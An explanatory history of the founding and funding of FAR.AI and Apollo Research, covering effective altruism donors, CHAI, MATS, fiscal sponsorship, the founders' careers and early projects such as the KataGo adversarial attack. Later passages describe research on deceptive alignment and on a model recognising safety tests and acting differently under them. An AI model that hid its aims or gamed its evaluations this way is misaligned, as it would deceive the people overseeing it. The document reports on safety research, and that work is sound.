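# The founding and funding of Apollo Research and FAR.AI

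## How newcomers entered AI safety research around 2022

FAR.AI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that its co-founder and chief executive, Adam Gleave, describes as an AI safety research institute. Apollo Research is a London company that tests AI models for "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. In 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

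FAR.AI began in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023, both as small groups of early-career researchers. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, was then a small field. Newcomers had a few ways to enter it, and a few donors provided most of the money. Many of those donors and the people they paid had ties to the effective altruism movement.

### Effective altruism and the case for funding AI safety

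People in the effective altruism (EA) movement try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and act on them. Scholars at Oxford University first formalized the idea. According to the movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. They look for large, neglected problems that extra effort could help to solve, which has led them to pay for malaria nets, campaign against factory farming and prepare for pandemics.

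It also led them to AI. The leading AI companies want to build systems at least as good as humans at every task. Systems that capable could give a few people extreme power or escape human control altogether. This would harm future generations as well as the present one, which matters greatly to "longtermists", who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Few people were working on the problem. *Effective altruism in depth* puts the number of researchers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to further human values even as they outgrow human abilities) at only a few thousand, compared with hundreds of thousands or even millions who make AI more powerful. The estimate comes from the movement itself, but nobody seriously disputes that the second group is larger.

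EA asks its followers to choose both their careers and their donations this way, so graduate students who accepted the argument had a reason to change their research topic, and rich donors had a reason to pay their stipends.

The most important donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that made AI risk a major priority in 2016. That year, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He worried about misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He observed that few organizations were already working on these risks, that most of them had links to effective altruism, and that very few of their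 staff had experience in mainstream machine learning.

Karnofsky's main doubt was whether anyone could do useful work so early. The technology might be more than a century away, and research aimed at it could easily be futile. But some technical problems already looked worth studying, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward signal. And even if the early research came to nothing, a funder could still increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks, who might be needed later. This second argument justifies paying for newcomers before they have results to show. Karnofsky saw "much room for debate" in giving the cause such priority. In a companion document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he listed both AI risk and the promise of the EA community among the subjects on which his views had shifted fairly dramatically.

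### The two large funders

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has paid for many of them. By May 2024 Open Philanthropy counted more than 240 grants in its programme on AI risk.

The other large funder of the time, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, has a changing group of independent assessors evaluate them, and recommends grants to donors, who then make the gifts. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on threats to human survival. BERI's money came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who has been SFF's main donor ever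 since. SFF has since grown, and it expects donors to distribute $63.64 million in its main round of 2026. SFF lists Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a source for many of the grants in that round, whereas the entries for 2025 name Tallinn. Before 2026, an SFF grant was good evidence that a group had found a backer other than Moskovitz, but since then one has to check the record of each grant.

The two funders also belonged to the same small network. Andrew Critch set up SFF with Tallinn's support and co-founded BERI. He worked as a research scientist at the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had helped launch, and in late 2022 he mentored at MATS, a training programme that Open Philanthropy funded.

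### A doctorate at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, was the most academic of the routes. Its head, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. AI systems are usually built to pursue a fixed objective as well as they can. CHAI's researchers instead want machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. One of their methods is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers the goal behind the actions.

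CHAI owed its start to Open Philanthropy, which in August 2016 recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career on it, and a major university would lend the subject standing within computer science. Russell had other money, including $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. Its staff gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

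Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, partly for student training. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $780,000 from SFF and a little over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pools smaller donations. Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the total from these three funders.

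CHAI offered newcomers several years of paid research under a well-known supervisor. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* reports that the centre funded and trained 25 to 30 doctoral students in the academic year 2020–21. It also took about seven interns a year, including some people in technical jobs who wanted to move into safety research. Alumni went to Stanford, Princeton, MIT and DeepMind. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended CHAI to donors. The recommendation was hardly independent of Open Philanthropy, because Founders Pledge relied on research by current and former Open Philanthropy staff and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it grants for other work.

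### Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students

Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship was open to full-time doctoral students in AI or machine learning anywhere in the world, at any stage of the degree. Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship* lists a stipend of $40,000 a year, another $10,000 a year for research costs, and tuition and fees, normally until the end of the fifth year. Applicants sent a CV, letters of recommendation and a two-page statement linking their research to catastrophic risks from AI. Fellows could later change topic, take internships where they liked and move their funding to another university.

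In 2021, Open Philanthropy chose four AI fellows from 397 applicants, about one in a hundred. The 2022 class had eleven students, with roughly $1.84 million in total funding over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists all eleven, including Gleave, who was then in the fifth year of his doctorate at Berkeley.

The list also suggests that the routes overlapped, since at least five of the eleven fellows had a tie to CHAI, a centre that the same grantmaker had launched. Gleave had been part of CHAI, as Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave* notes. Another fellow had two of CHAI's leaders as his advisers, and three more had interned or done research there. A doctorate at CHAI and an Open Philanthropy fellowship are therefore weak evidence of two separate judgements about the same person, though the overlap need not be favouritism, since few other places trained students in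 the subject. The fellowship is not currently accepting new applicants.

### MATS

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, let newcomers try AI safety research for a few months, whereas a doctorate takes about five years. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the program jointly with BERI, so early documents call it SERI MATS.

The announcement for winter 2022, *SERI MATS Program*, describes ideal applicants as people who knew the field about as well as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. They had also done technical research, preferably at postgraduate level, and strongly wanted a career in alignment, "particularly on longtermist grounds". The organizers encouraged people who fell short of these criteria to apply anyway. Each mentor set selection questions, some of them hard, and applicants could apply to several mentors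 at once.

Admitted scholars began with six weeks of online training, at 10 to 20 hours a week. A smaller number then went to Berkeley for two months of full-time research, and some could stay on for another two months, there or possibly in London. The mentor, an established alignment researcher, usually chose the project's initial direction and met the scholar for an hour or two a week. Scholars were supposed to become more independent over the programme. Between meetings, they had seminars and workshops, and support from teaching assistants and other scholars.

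The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the Effective Altruism Funds, offered $6,000 for completing the training and $16,000 for the research period. Open Philanthropy covered other costs. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records $1,008,127 for the second cohort, and Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,538,000 for the third, the winter 2022 cohort.

The organizers expected that after the program some scholars would continue in academia and others would find jobs at alignment organizations. They listed more than a dozen such organizations, including CHAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the young FAR.AI. Scholars could also work independently on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund. The field lost the FTX Future Fund, its third large funder, in November 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had paid for the fund, went bankrupt.

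MATS kept growing. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports 20 mentors and 63 scholars, 48% of whom were still studying for a degree. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The main programme now lasts 10 to 12 weeks, fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months, and applicants no longer need experience in AI safety.

It is harder to say how much difference the programme makes. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruiting notice, reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded an organization in the area. MATS later gave a figure of 75% for those who took part before 2026. These are the programme's own counts, and they lack a comparison group. MATS picked people who already wanted this career, and many of them would presumably have found another way in. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, says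 in the same notice that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He has since become a mentor in the programme, so he is not a neutral source, but he is in a better position to know than any outsider.

Some of Apollo's founders came from Epoch and Conjecture. Epoch is a research organization that tracks trends in AI and forecasts its progress, and Hobbhahn worked on forecasting there, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. Conjecture is an AI safety company that started in London in 2022 and also supported MATS.

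### How a new group could take money before it was a charity

A few researchers who have come through one of these routes and found a funder who likes their plan still need an organization that can receive the money. In the United States, to become a tax-exempt charity, a group must incorporate, appoint a board and apply to the tax authorities, which can take many months. Large donors often cannot or will not wait, and many find it much simpler to give to an existing charity. SFF, for example, keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Such a fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, ordinarily to other charities.

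Fiscal sponsorship is the usual way around the problem. A registered charity, the sponsor, agrees to take the project under its wing. In the most common arrangement, it works like this:

1. The project's leaders sign an agreement with the sponsor. Legally the project becomes part of the sponsor, though it keeps its own name and its leaders direct the daily work.
2. The donor pays the sponsor and earmarks the gift for the project. The sponsor holds the money and tracks it separately from its other funds.
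3. The sponsor keeps a fee, often between 5% and 10%, for its administrative work. At 7%, a grant of $500,000 leaves the project with $465,000.
4. The sponsor employs the staff. It runs the payroll, signs the contracts, pays the bills and files the accounts.
5. If the project later sets up its own charity, the sponsor can transfer the remaining money, and the staff move to the new employer.

In a looser form of sponsorship, the project is already a separate legal entity and employs its own people. The sponsor receives the donation and grants it to the project.

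New groups accept the fee because they can start work within weeks and leave the paperwork to an experienced sponsor. An American sponsor also helps groups outside the United States, because it spares American foundations the extra checks they must make before giving to most foreign organizations. Besides paying the fee, groups give up final control over their spending to the sponsor's board, because the sponsor is legally responsible for the money.

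Because of sponsorship, anyone who searches grant records only for direct payments to a young organization can also easily miss its first grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has one column for the organization it wants to support and another for the "receiving charity". In the 2026 round, the money for AI Safety Camp, a training programme, goes to a charity called Ashgro, and the money for the research group AI Impacts goes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS went to BERI for the second cohort and to a charity called AI Safety Support for the third, although its notices use the word "collaboration", not "sponsorship".

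## FAR.AI's founders and first projects, 2021 to 2022

FAR.AI's first grant went to a group with another name, the "Language Model Safety Fund". Open Philanthropy recommended $425,800 for the fund in October 2021, nine months before FAR.AI's public launch. According to Good Ventures, Ethan Perez led the fund and planned to hire and supervise four engineers. The money was for salaries and equipment for projects on misalignment in language models, meaning cases where a model does something other than what people want from it.

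Open Philanthropy later listed the same grant under the Fund for Alignment Research, FAR.AI's original name. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant data, lists the recipient as FAR.AI in its entry *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment*. All three listings give the same description of Perez's plans, so they refer to one grant under three recipient names, which should be counted only once in FAR.AI's income.

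Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant for Perez's projects, to the Fund for Alignment Research, and presented it as a follow-up to its "October 2021 support". The funder evidently regarded the recipients of both grants as one organization. Perez may have renamed his fund when others joined, or merged it with a group that Adam Gleave was setting up. Gleave dates his start as FAR.AI's chief executive to January 2022, so he and Perez were probably working together within a few months of the first grant.

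### The four researchers who led it

Gleave publicly announced the fund on 6 July 2022 in an EA Forum post, *Fund for Alignment Research (FAR)*. The post listed Perez, Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi as the fund's leaders. Perez had just finished his doctorate, and the other three were still working on theirs.

Perez did his undergraduate degree at Rice University and his doctorate at New York University. Open Philanthropy helped fund the doctorate. During those years he also spent time at DeepMind, Facebook's AI lab and Google, according to FAR.AI's profile *Ethan Perez*. He considered postponing the doctorate to start a robotics company with a friend, but decided against it after a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. His thesis was on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models. In 2022 he became a research scientist at Anthropic,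 a leading AI company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez*.

FAR.AI now describes Perez only as having "previously collaborated" with it, which understates his role. He led the group's first grant, and his name came first in the launch post. The wording may reflect his move to Anthropic, where he worked full-time from the year of the launch.

According to the CV on his website, Gleave studied computer science at Cambridge from 2012 to 2016 and came first of 31 students in his master's course. He interned twice at the trading firm Jane Street, then spent most of a year at GSA Capital, a quantitative hedge fund, where he devised a strategy for trading futures. Some effective altruists then chose finance to give away much of their pay. Gleave may have been one of them, since the press coverage listed on his CV includes a June 2015 *Telegraph* article called "The new high fliers giving it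 all away".

In 2017 Gleave moved to Berkeley for a doctorate under Stuart Russell, which he completed in 2022. His thesis was on getting advanced automated systems to act reliably in line with human preferences. He did two internships at DeepMind during the doctorate, which short biographies tend to mention only as a previous workplace. Both internships concerned reward functions, the rules used to score an AI system's behaviour during training. In 2019 he worked with Jan Leike on how to evaluate a reward function that a system has learned from data. In early 2021 he and Geoffrey Irving studied whether reward models for language can estimate their own uncertainty. The Open Philanthropy fellowship came towards the end of the doctorate. His CV gives the year as 2021, while Open Philanthropy placed him in its class of 2022.

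Gleave was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, the EA fund that later paid stipends to MATS scholars, from February 2020 to January 2022. He and three to five other managers directed more than $6 million in grants. His short biography on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, lists the same years. Both accounts presumably come from Gleave himself, but others could easily contradict a false claim about such a public role.

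Gleave had spent two years deciding which applicants in the field to fund before he raised money for an AI safety organization himself. He would have known how funders judge a proposal, and probably knew many of them in person. He had also volunteered as a career mentor at 80,000 Hours for a couple of hours a week in 2018 and 2019. By his own dates, he left the Long-Term Future Fund the same month he started at FAR.AI, which limited the conflict of interest.

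The other two leaders had a smaller part in what followed. Emmons, like Gleave, was a doctoral student of Russell's at CHAI. MATS's and FAR.AI's profiles of him, both titled *Scott Emmons*, credit him as a co-founder, and he was a research adviser to FAR.AI before going to Google DeepMind. Shi was at Columbia University, supervised by the statistician David Blei. FAR.AI's *Claudia Shi* describes her interest as applying ideas from the study of cause and effect to AI alignment.

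### Karl Berzins

FAR.AI now lists two co-founders on its leadership team, Gleave and its president, Karl Berzins. Berzins's background is quite different from that of the four researchers. He has degrees in engineering and commerce from the University of New South Wales. According to FAR.AI's *Karl Berzins*, he spent three years in management roles at the conglomerate Swire and was chief of staff at a software company in Berlin. He then became head of strategy and acting chief operating officer at Advanced Navigation, an Australian maker of robotics and navigation systems.

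He was an experienced manager with no publications on his profile, so "early-career researcher" does not describe him, although it does describe Gleave, Perez, Emmons and Shi.

It is unclear when Berzins joined FAR.AI. Neither the launch post of July 2022 nor *Operations Manager* (2022), a job advert from the same month, mentions him. The advert was for the first member of FAR.AI's operations team. Until then, executives and other staff had shared the recruitment, accounts and purchasing. By December 2023, Berzins was chief operating officer. He probably arrived after the launch and took over the running of the organization while it was still very young, but he could have been helping earlier without a public title. "Co-founder" is a loose term that young organizations often extend to people who join in the first year or so.

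### July or October 2022?

FAR.AI launched publicly in July 2022, the date *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) gives for its "inception". It became a separate legal entity when it incorporated in October 2022, according to *Financials and Transparency*. For most of that year, it was a project of a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund.

The work began before either date. By July 2022, FAR.AI already had the equivalent of six full-time staff and had produced some research. October 2021 is a better date for when someone first received money to do what FAR.AI later did.

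FAR.AI was probably not a spin-off from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, although some aggregator sites describe it as one. There seems to be no primary source for their account. FAR.AI's earliest grant went to a fund led by Perez, and its sponsor in 2022 was the Players Philanthropy Fund. Gleave's CV, which goes back to a summer job in 2012, does not mention Redwood, and neither do the published biographies of the other early leaders. In mid-2022, the Alignment Newsletter's *Survey on AI alignment* carried job adverts from both groups as separate organizations. The adverts alone would not rule out an earlier split, but together with the grant records they make one very unlikely.

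The mistake is understandable because Redwood ran Constellation, a shared office for longtermist organizations, and FAR.AI opened its own shared office in Berkeley in March 2023. More recently, the two have organized a conference together. Unless a document from either organization supports the story, it is best treated as an error.

### Hiring engineers for other people's research

FAR.AI's founders had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them. Many capable people also wanted to work on AI safety but lacked what the launch post called a "stepping stone" into the field. Gleave saw large organizations pursuing a few research agendas at scale, while graduate students and independent researchers worked on many others alone or in teams of two or three. He believed that some of those small projects deserved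 far more staff.

FAR.AI responded by recruiting, training and paying research engineers and communications specialists to work on other researchers' projects. It chose researchers with an established track record, whom it called partners, and they set the direction of the research. The partners paid nothing at first, because FAR.AI covered the cost from funding it could spend as it chose. It planned to charge heavy users at cost later, and to help them raise the money. If a project went well, FAR.AI could assign more people to it.

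Research engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour on renewable contracts of 6 to 12 months. The staff were contractors partly because FAR.AI's fiscal sponsorship did not allow it to employ people directly. FAR.AI told applicants they might become employees once it was independent.

BERI already did something similar for university groups, and FAR.AI expected to support many of the same people. The launch post described BERI as offering "operations as a service" and FAR.AI as offering "a technical team as a service". BERI mostly hired people whom a research group had asked for, whereas FAR.AI built and managed its own team. BERI also worked mainly with whole labs, and FAR.AI with individuals. If demand outgrew the team, FAR.AI would favour the agendas it considered most promising.

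That last rule raises a problem, because the four core partners whose agendas FAR.AI supported in July 2022, Gleave, Emmons, Perez and Shi, also led it. They were "outside" researchers only because each had a university or an employer elsewhere. A small group of friends or colleagues had raised money to hire assistants for their own research, and would also judge whose research deserved help. This isn't necessarily a bad way to start, since the founders knew their own needs best and could find faults in the model quickly. FAR.AI described the arrangement as a test, and was trying out collaborations with the labs of Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley and David Krueger at Cambridge, and with several individual researchers. It intended to add partners within three to six months.

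Tomek Korbak's time at FAR.AI is an example of how its approach could work for a junior researcher. According to FAR.AI's *Tomek Korbak*, he worked there with Perez and Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University, on aligning language models with human preferences. He is now at OpenAI.

FAR.AI had changed its original model by December 2023. According to *What's New at FAR.AI*, it had 12 full-time staff and did most of its research in-house. It still collaborated with outsiders, but it now chose the research directions and ran the projects itself. It also ran workshops and a shared office, FAR.Labs, which had about 40 members and whose tenants included MATS. Gleave, the only one of the four original leaders still in charge, led FAR.AI with Berzins.

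### The first projects

The early research followed the interests of the partners, and Perez's share of it was close to what Open Philanthropy had paid for in 2021. One project looked for a better way to teach language models what people want. Developers commonly show a person two answers and ask which is better, which yields very little information for each judgement. Perez and his collaborators instead had people write a sentence or two of criticism. The method has three steps:

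1. The model reads its first answer together with the criticism and writes several revised versions.
2. The researchers select the revision that best matches the criticism.
3. They train the model to produce the selected revision directly, without the criticism.

Another project was the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Such tasks matter for safety because developers usually expect larger models to do better and might not look for exceptions. The organizers received 99 entries and published 11 examples in 2023. By the launch in July 2022, Perez and his co-authors had also argued in a theoretical paper that a standard fine-tuning method has a flaw that can make the range of a model's answers too narrow.

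Gleave's projects continued his doctoral research on rewards and robustness. One was "imitation", a free software library for training AI systems on examples of human behaviour, which he wrote with Emmons, Russell and others. FAR.AI became known for an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In July 2022, the Fund for Alignment Research was still advertising for engineers to look for weaknesses in KataGo, and by November the press had reported the first results. Tony Wang, Gleave and nine colleagues presented the full paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, at a leading machine learning conference in 2023.

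The idea goes back to a 2020 paper by Gleave, Russell and others. They took programs that controlled simulated humanoid robots in simple contests, such as taking and saving penalty kicks. They left one program unchanged and trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent often won without really playing. As a goalkeeper, for example, it might collapse on the ground in a strange position, which disrupted the kicker so badly that it failed to score. Four of the paper's six authors, including Gleave and Russell, also worked on the Go attack.

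The Go attack used the same approach against a much stronger opponent. Go programs normally improve by playing copies of themselves, but the researchers' program played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only how to exploit it. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones. Before each move it looked ahead, using KataGo's own neural network to predict the replies. The method therefore required unlimited access to KataGo's network, which an attacker would not always have with a commercial system.

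Their first version won over 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched enough to play at a nearly superhuman level. But it won on a technicality, by luring KataGo into ending the game early, while some of the attacker's stones were still on the board. Human players would normally have treated those stones as dead and given KataGo the win, but the stones weren't dead under the strict scoring rules that computers use. It was reasonable to doubt whether this counted as beating KataGo at Go.

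The second version is harder to dismiss because it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and it won by capturing stones. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then quietly surrounds it. KataGo seems to misjudge the danger and does not defend the ring until too late. A person can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and co-author of the paper, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

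The attacking program had found a blind spot that KataGo still had after millions of practice games against itself. It was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat the first version. The main lesson for AI safety was that a system can be far better than humans on average and still fail badly when someone searches for its weaknesses. The result may not extend to other kinds of AI, but Go was a favourable case for the defender, with fixed rules and a very capable program. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three ways of defending Go programs. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers.

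## Apollo's founders and first team, 2022 to 2023

While FAR.AI's researchers were attacking KataGo, most of Apollo Research's future founders were finishing degrees, taking part in short training programmes or working at Conjecture, the London start-up. Apollo launched on 30 May 2023 with a post on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. It started with eight members, which it called "an unusually large team". The founders expected a team of that size to work because many of them already knew each other as colleagues and all eight agreed on a fairly concrete research plan.

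### Marius Hobbhahn

Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, grew up in Nuremberg and went to university in Tübingen in 2015. His CV lists bachelor's degrees in cognitive science and computer science and a master's in machine learning. In 2020 he started a doctorate under Philipp Hennig on Bayesian machine learning, in which a model estimates how uncertain it is about its own predictions. These calculations tend to be slow, and he looked for ways to make them practical for larger models. He was still writing his thesis when he started Apollo. He says in the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* that he learned many of the foundations for his current work there.

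He moved into AI safety while doing his doctorate. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, the group Apollo would later compare itself with, supervised him at AI Safety Camp, where small teams of newcomers do a research project. The Long-Term Future Fund paid him to do independent research in 2022. Emergent Ventures, a grant programme with no formal tie to effective altruism, paid him to explore whether Bayesian methods could help with AI safety. He also set up a scheme that matched newcomers with experienced mentors, and reviewed articles for the Open Philanthropy team that investigates the big questions behind its grantmaking. From June 2022 to April 2023 he was a part-time research fellow at Epoch. By the time he needed money for Apollo, people at two of the field's main funders had reason to know his work.

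In the winter of 2022–23, Hobbhahn joined MATS under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic. There he studied what became Apollo's central concern, deceptive alignment, which is the possibility that a model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones.

Hobbhahn says that Apollo would probably not exist without MATS. In a testimonial for MATS, he explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it is hard to find people who have a similar research agenda and are also enjoyable to work with. At MATS, the future founders could get to know each other and follow each other's research without committing to anything.

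### Lee Sharkey and his colleagues at Conjecture

Sharkey, the other main founder, led Apollo's research and strategy. He studied medicine and neuroscience at Cambridge and was a public health consultant at the World Health Organization before moving into AI, according to The Org's *Lee Sharkey*, a business directory profile. He then became a research engineer at Conjecture. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he worked there on sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

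A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret. One proposed explanation, called "superposition", is that the network represents more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a pattern across many neurons, with the patterns overlapping. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activity from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. If this works, each feature on the list should have a clearer meaning than any single neuron.

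Sharkey published early results from this method in December 2022 with two Conjecture colleagues, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. All three had also contributed to another Conjecture paper on interpretability that autumn. In May 2023 they were among Apollo's eight starting members. Conjecture had meanwhile turned from interpretability to a plan for AI systems that imitate human reasoning, and many of its interpretability researchers left. This probably made it easier for Apollo to recruit them.

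Millidge was the most senior researcher of the eight. According to his CV, he earned a doctorate in machine learning and computational neuroscience at Edinburgh, then held a research post at Oxford, and became Conjecture's head of research in September 2022, managing four researchers and two interns. He describes himself as "one of four cofounders" of Apollo, where he helped raise funds, hire staff and choose the organization's direction. He left in July 2023 to start Zyphra, an AI company. Apollo crossed his name off the list in its launch post and added that he had left on good terms.

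Apollo Research's early staff page, *Our Team*, lists only Hobbhahn and Sharkey as co-founders. If Millidge's count is right, the fourth co-founder was probably Chris Akin, who ran the organization with Hobbhahn and Sharkey after Millidge left, but Apollo calls him only its chief operating officer.

Braun had been a professional poker player and represented Australia in junior bridge. He then built models that predicted sports results, and worked on AI for bridge at NukkAI, a French company. An early CV also lists AI Safety Camp, a machine learning bootcamp that Redwood Research ran in January 2022, and a "deep familiarity" with the ideas of effective altruism since 2016. He had graduated from the University of Sydney with the University Medal a month before the bootcamp. According to his website, he became a research engineer at Conjecture and then Apollo's lead engineer.

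### Lucius Bushnaq and Mikita Balesni

Bushnaq, who has a doctorate in physics, joined Apollo as an interpretability research scientist. He entered the field through AI Safety Camp in spring 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund then funded his team to continue its project. Bushnaq writes on the EA Forum that he might never have become an AI safety researcher without the camp, and that MATS could not have replaced it for him. Two years later, he counted five other people at Apollo who had been through the camp, and said that his project there was "basically still continuing at Apollo". He was not neutral, since he was defending the camp when it was short of money and had given it €5,000. But Hobbhahn and Braun both list the camp on their CVs, which supports his account.

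At least three of the eight starting members had attended AI Safety Camp, and three had worked at Conjecture. Only two, Hobbhahn and Balesni, seem to have been MATS scholars. Hobbhahn credits MATS with introducing the founders to each other. He may be right, since Conjecture was the fiscal sponsor of MATS in London and the two groups could easily have met there.

Balesni's mentor at MATS was Owain Evans, and they studied what language models can infer from facts seen only in training. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin speaks German. When they later told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German without having seen an example of Pangolin doing so. A model that can do this might also learn about a safety test during training, then later recognize the test and behave accordingly, which would be a problem for anyone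 running it. Balesni also helped discover the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

### Jérémy Scheurer and the link to FAR.AI

Scheurer connects Apollo directly to FAR.AI. He has a master's degree in computer science from ETH Zürich and worked at FAR.AI with Ethan Perez on aligning language models with human preferences, according to MATS's *Jérémy Scheurer*. Their joint papers support this. Scheurer is the first author and Perez the last author of *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), which describes one of FAR.AI's early projects, a method of teaching a model with written criticism. They published *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) with Tomek Korbak, another of Perez's junior colleagues at FAR.AI.

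The first paper began by testing, with a simple task, whether models could use criticism at all. The researchers gave a model a sentence with up to ten offensive words and told it to remove up to three specific ones. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the target sentence. Only the largest models they tried, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded with any regularity, so they used only those in their later experiments.

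The paper appeared in April 2022, three months before FAR.AI's public launch but six months after Open Philanthropy recommended the grant for Perez to hire engineers. That grant may have funded Scheurer's position, though his biography does not give dates. He joined Apollo some months after its launch.

He brought experience of FAR.AI's research to Apollo, but Apollo was not an offshoot of FAR.AI. None of Apollo's three leaders had worked at FAR.AI, and Apollo's research plan drew much more on Conjecture and MATS. People later moved from Apollo to FAR.AI too. Stefan Heimersheim, an astronomer by training who worked on interpretability at Apollo, is now at FAR.AI, as its profile *Stefan Heimersheim* shows.

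### Chris Akin

Akin was the only one of the eight without a research or engineering background. He had spent fifteen years building operations and sales teams, some of them in businesses with a social purpose, and had launched consumer brands in East Africa, according to Foresight Institute's *Chris Akin*. The Org's *Christopher Akin* lists his earlier jobs as vice president of global sales at BURN Manufacturing, which makes cooking stoves, and strategy consultant at CLA Consulting. He had also founded two companies. At Apollo he took charge of finance, hiring, and legal and commercial work.

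Calling Akin an early-career founder would be misleading, as it would be for Karl Berzins at FAR.AI. The term describes the researchers better, though Millidge had finished his doctorate two years earlier and Braun had worked outside AI safety for several years.

| Starting member | Role in the launch post | Earlier employer or programme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Director and chief executive | Epoch, MATS | Hobbhahn |
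| Beren Millidge | None given | Conjecture | Millidge |
| Lee Sharkey | Research and strategy lead | Conjecture | MATS |
| Chris Akin | Chief operating officer | BURN Manufacturing | The Org |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Research scientist | AI Safety Camp | Bushnaq |
| Dan Braun | Lead engineer | Conjecture | Braun |
| Mikita Balesni | Research scientist | MATS | Balesni |
| Jérémy Scheurer | Research scientist, joining later | FAR.AI | MATS |

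### Deception as the central risk

Apollo's founders built the organization around deceptive alignment, which Hobbhahn had studied at MATS. They thought that many of the worst outcomes from AI would involve it. They also thought that with a way to detect deception, developers could give models better feedback in training, lawmakers would have concrete failures to point to, and AI companies would know whether a model was safe to release.

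They planned to look for deception using behavioural evaluations and interpretability research. Behavioural evaluations test what a model does in a given situation, sometimes after the testers have trained it further to bring out a hidden ability. Interpretability researchers look inside the model for the reasons behind its behaviour. Hobbhahn, then 27, compared behavioural evaluations to psychology in an interview for Prospect's *Can we make AI safe?* (2023). At the time, Apollo shared an office in Whitechapel, east London, with several other AI safety teams. Hobbhahn and his colleagues had named the organisation after the Greek god mainly because he is associated with truth and light.

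Apollo's founders worked on both behavioural tests and interpretability because a model that is good enough at deception could recognize a behavioural test and pass it. They expected sufficiently capable models to eventually fool every such test, so testers would need some access to the models' internals. But interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most advanced models, so they started two separate teams and hoped to combine their methods later. The plan was risky because if interpretability did not improve fast enough, Apollo would be left with tests that its founders expected to fail. They promised that if they found their tools inadequate, they would say so publicly and argue against the release of potentially dangerous models.

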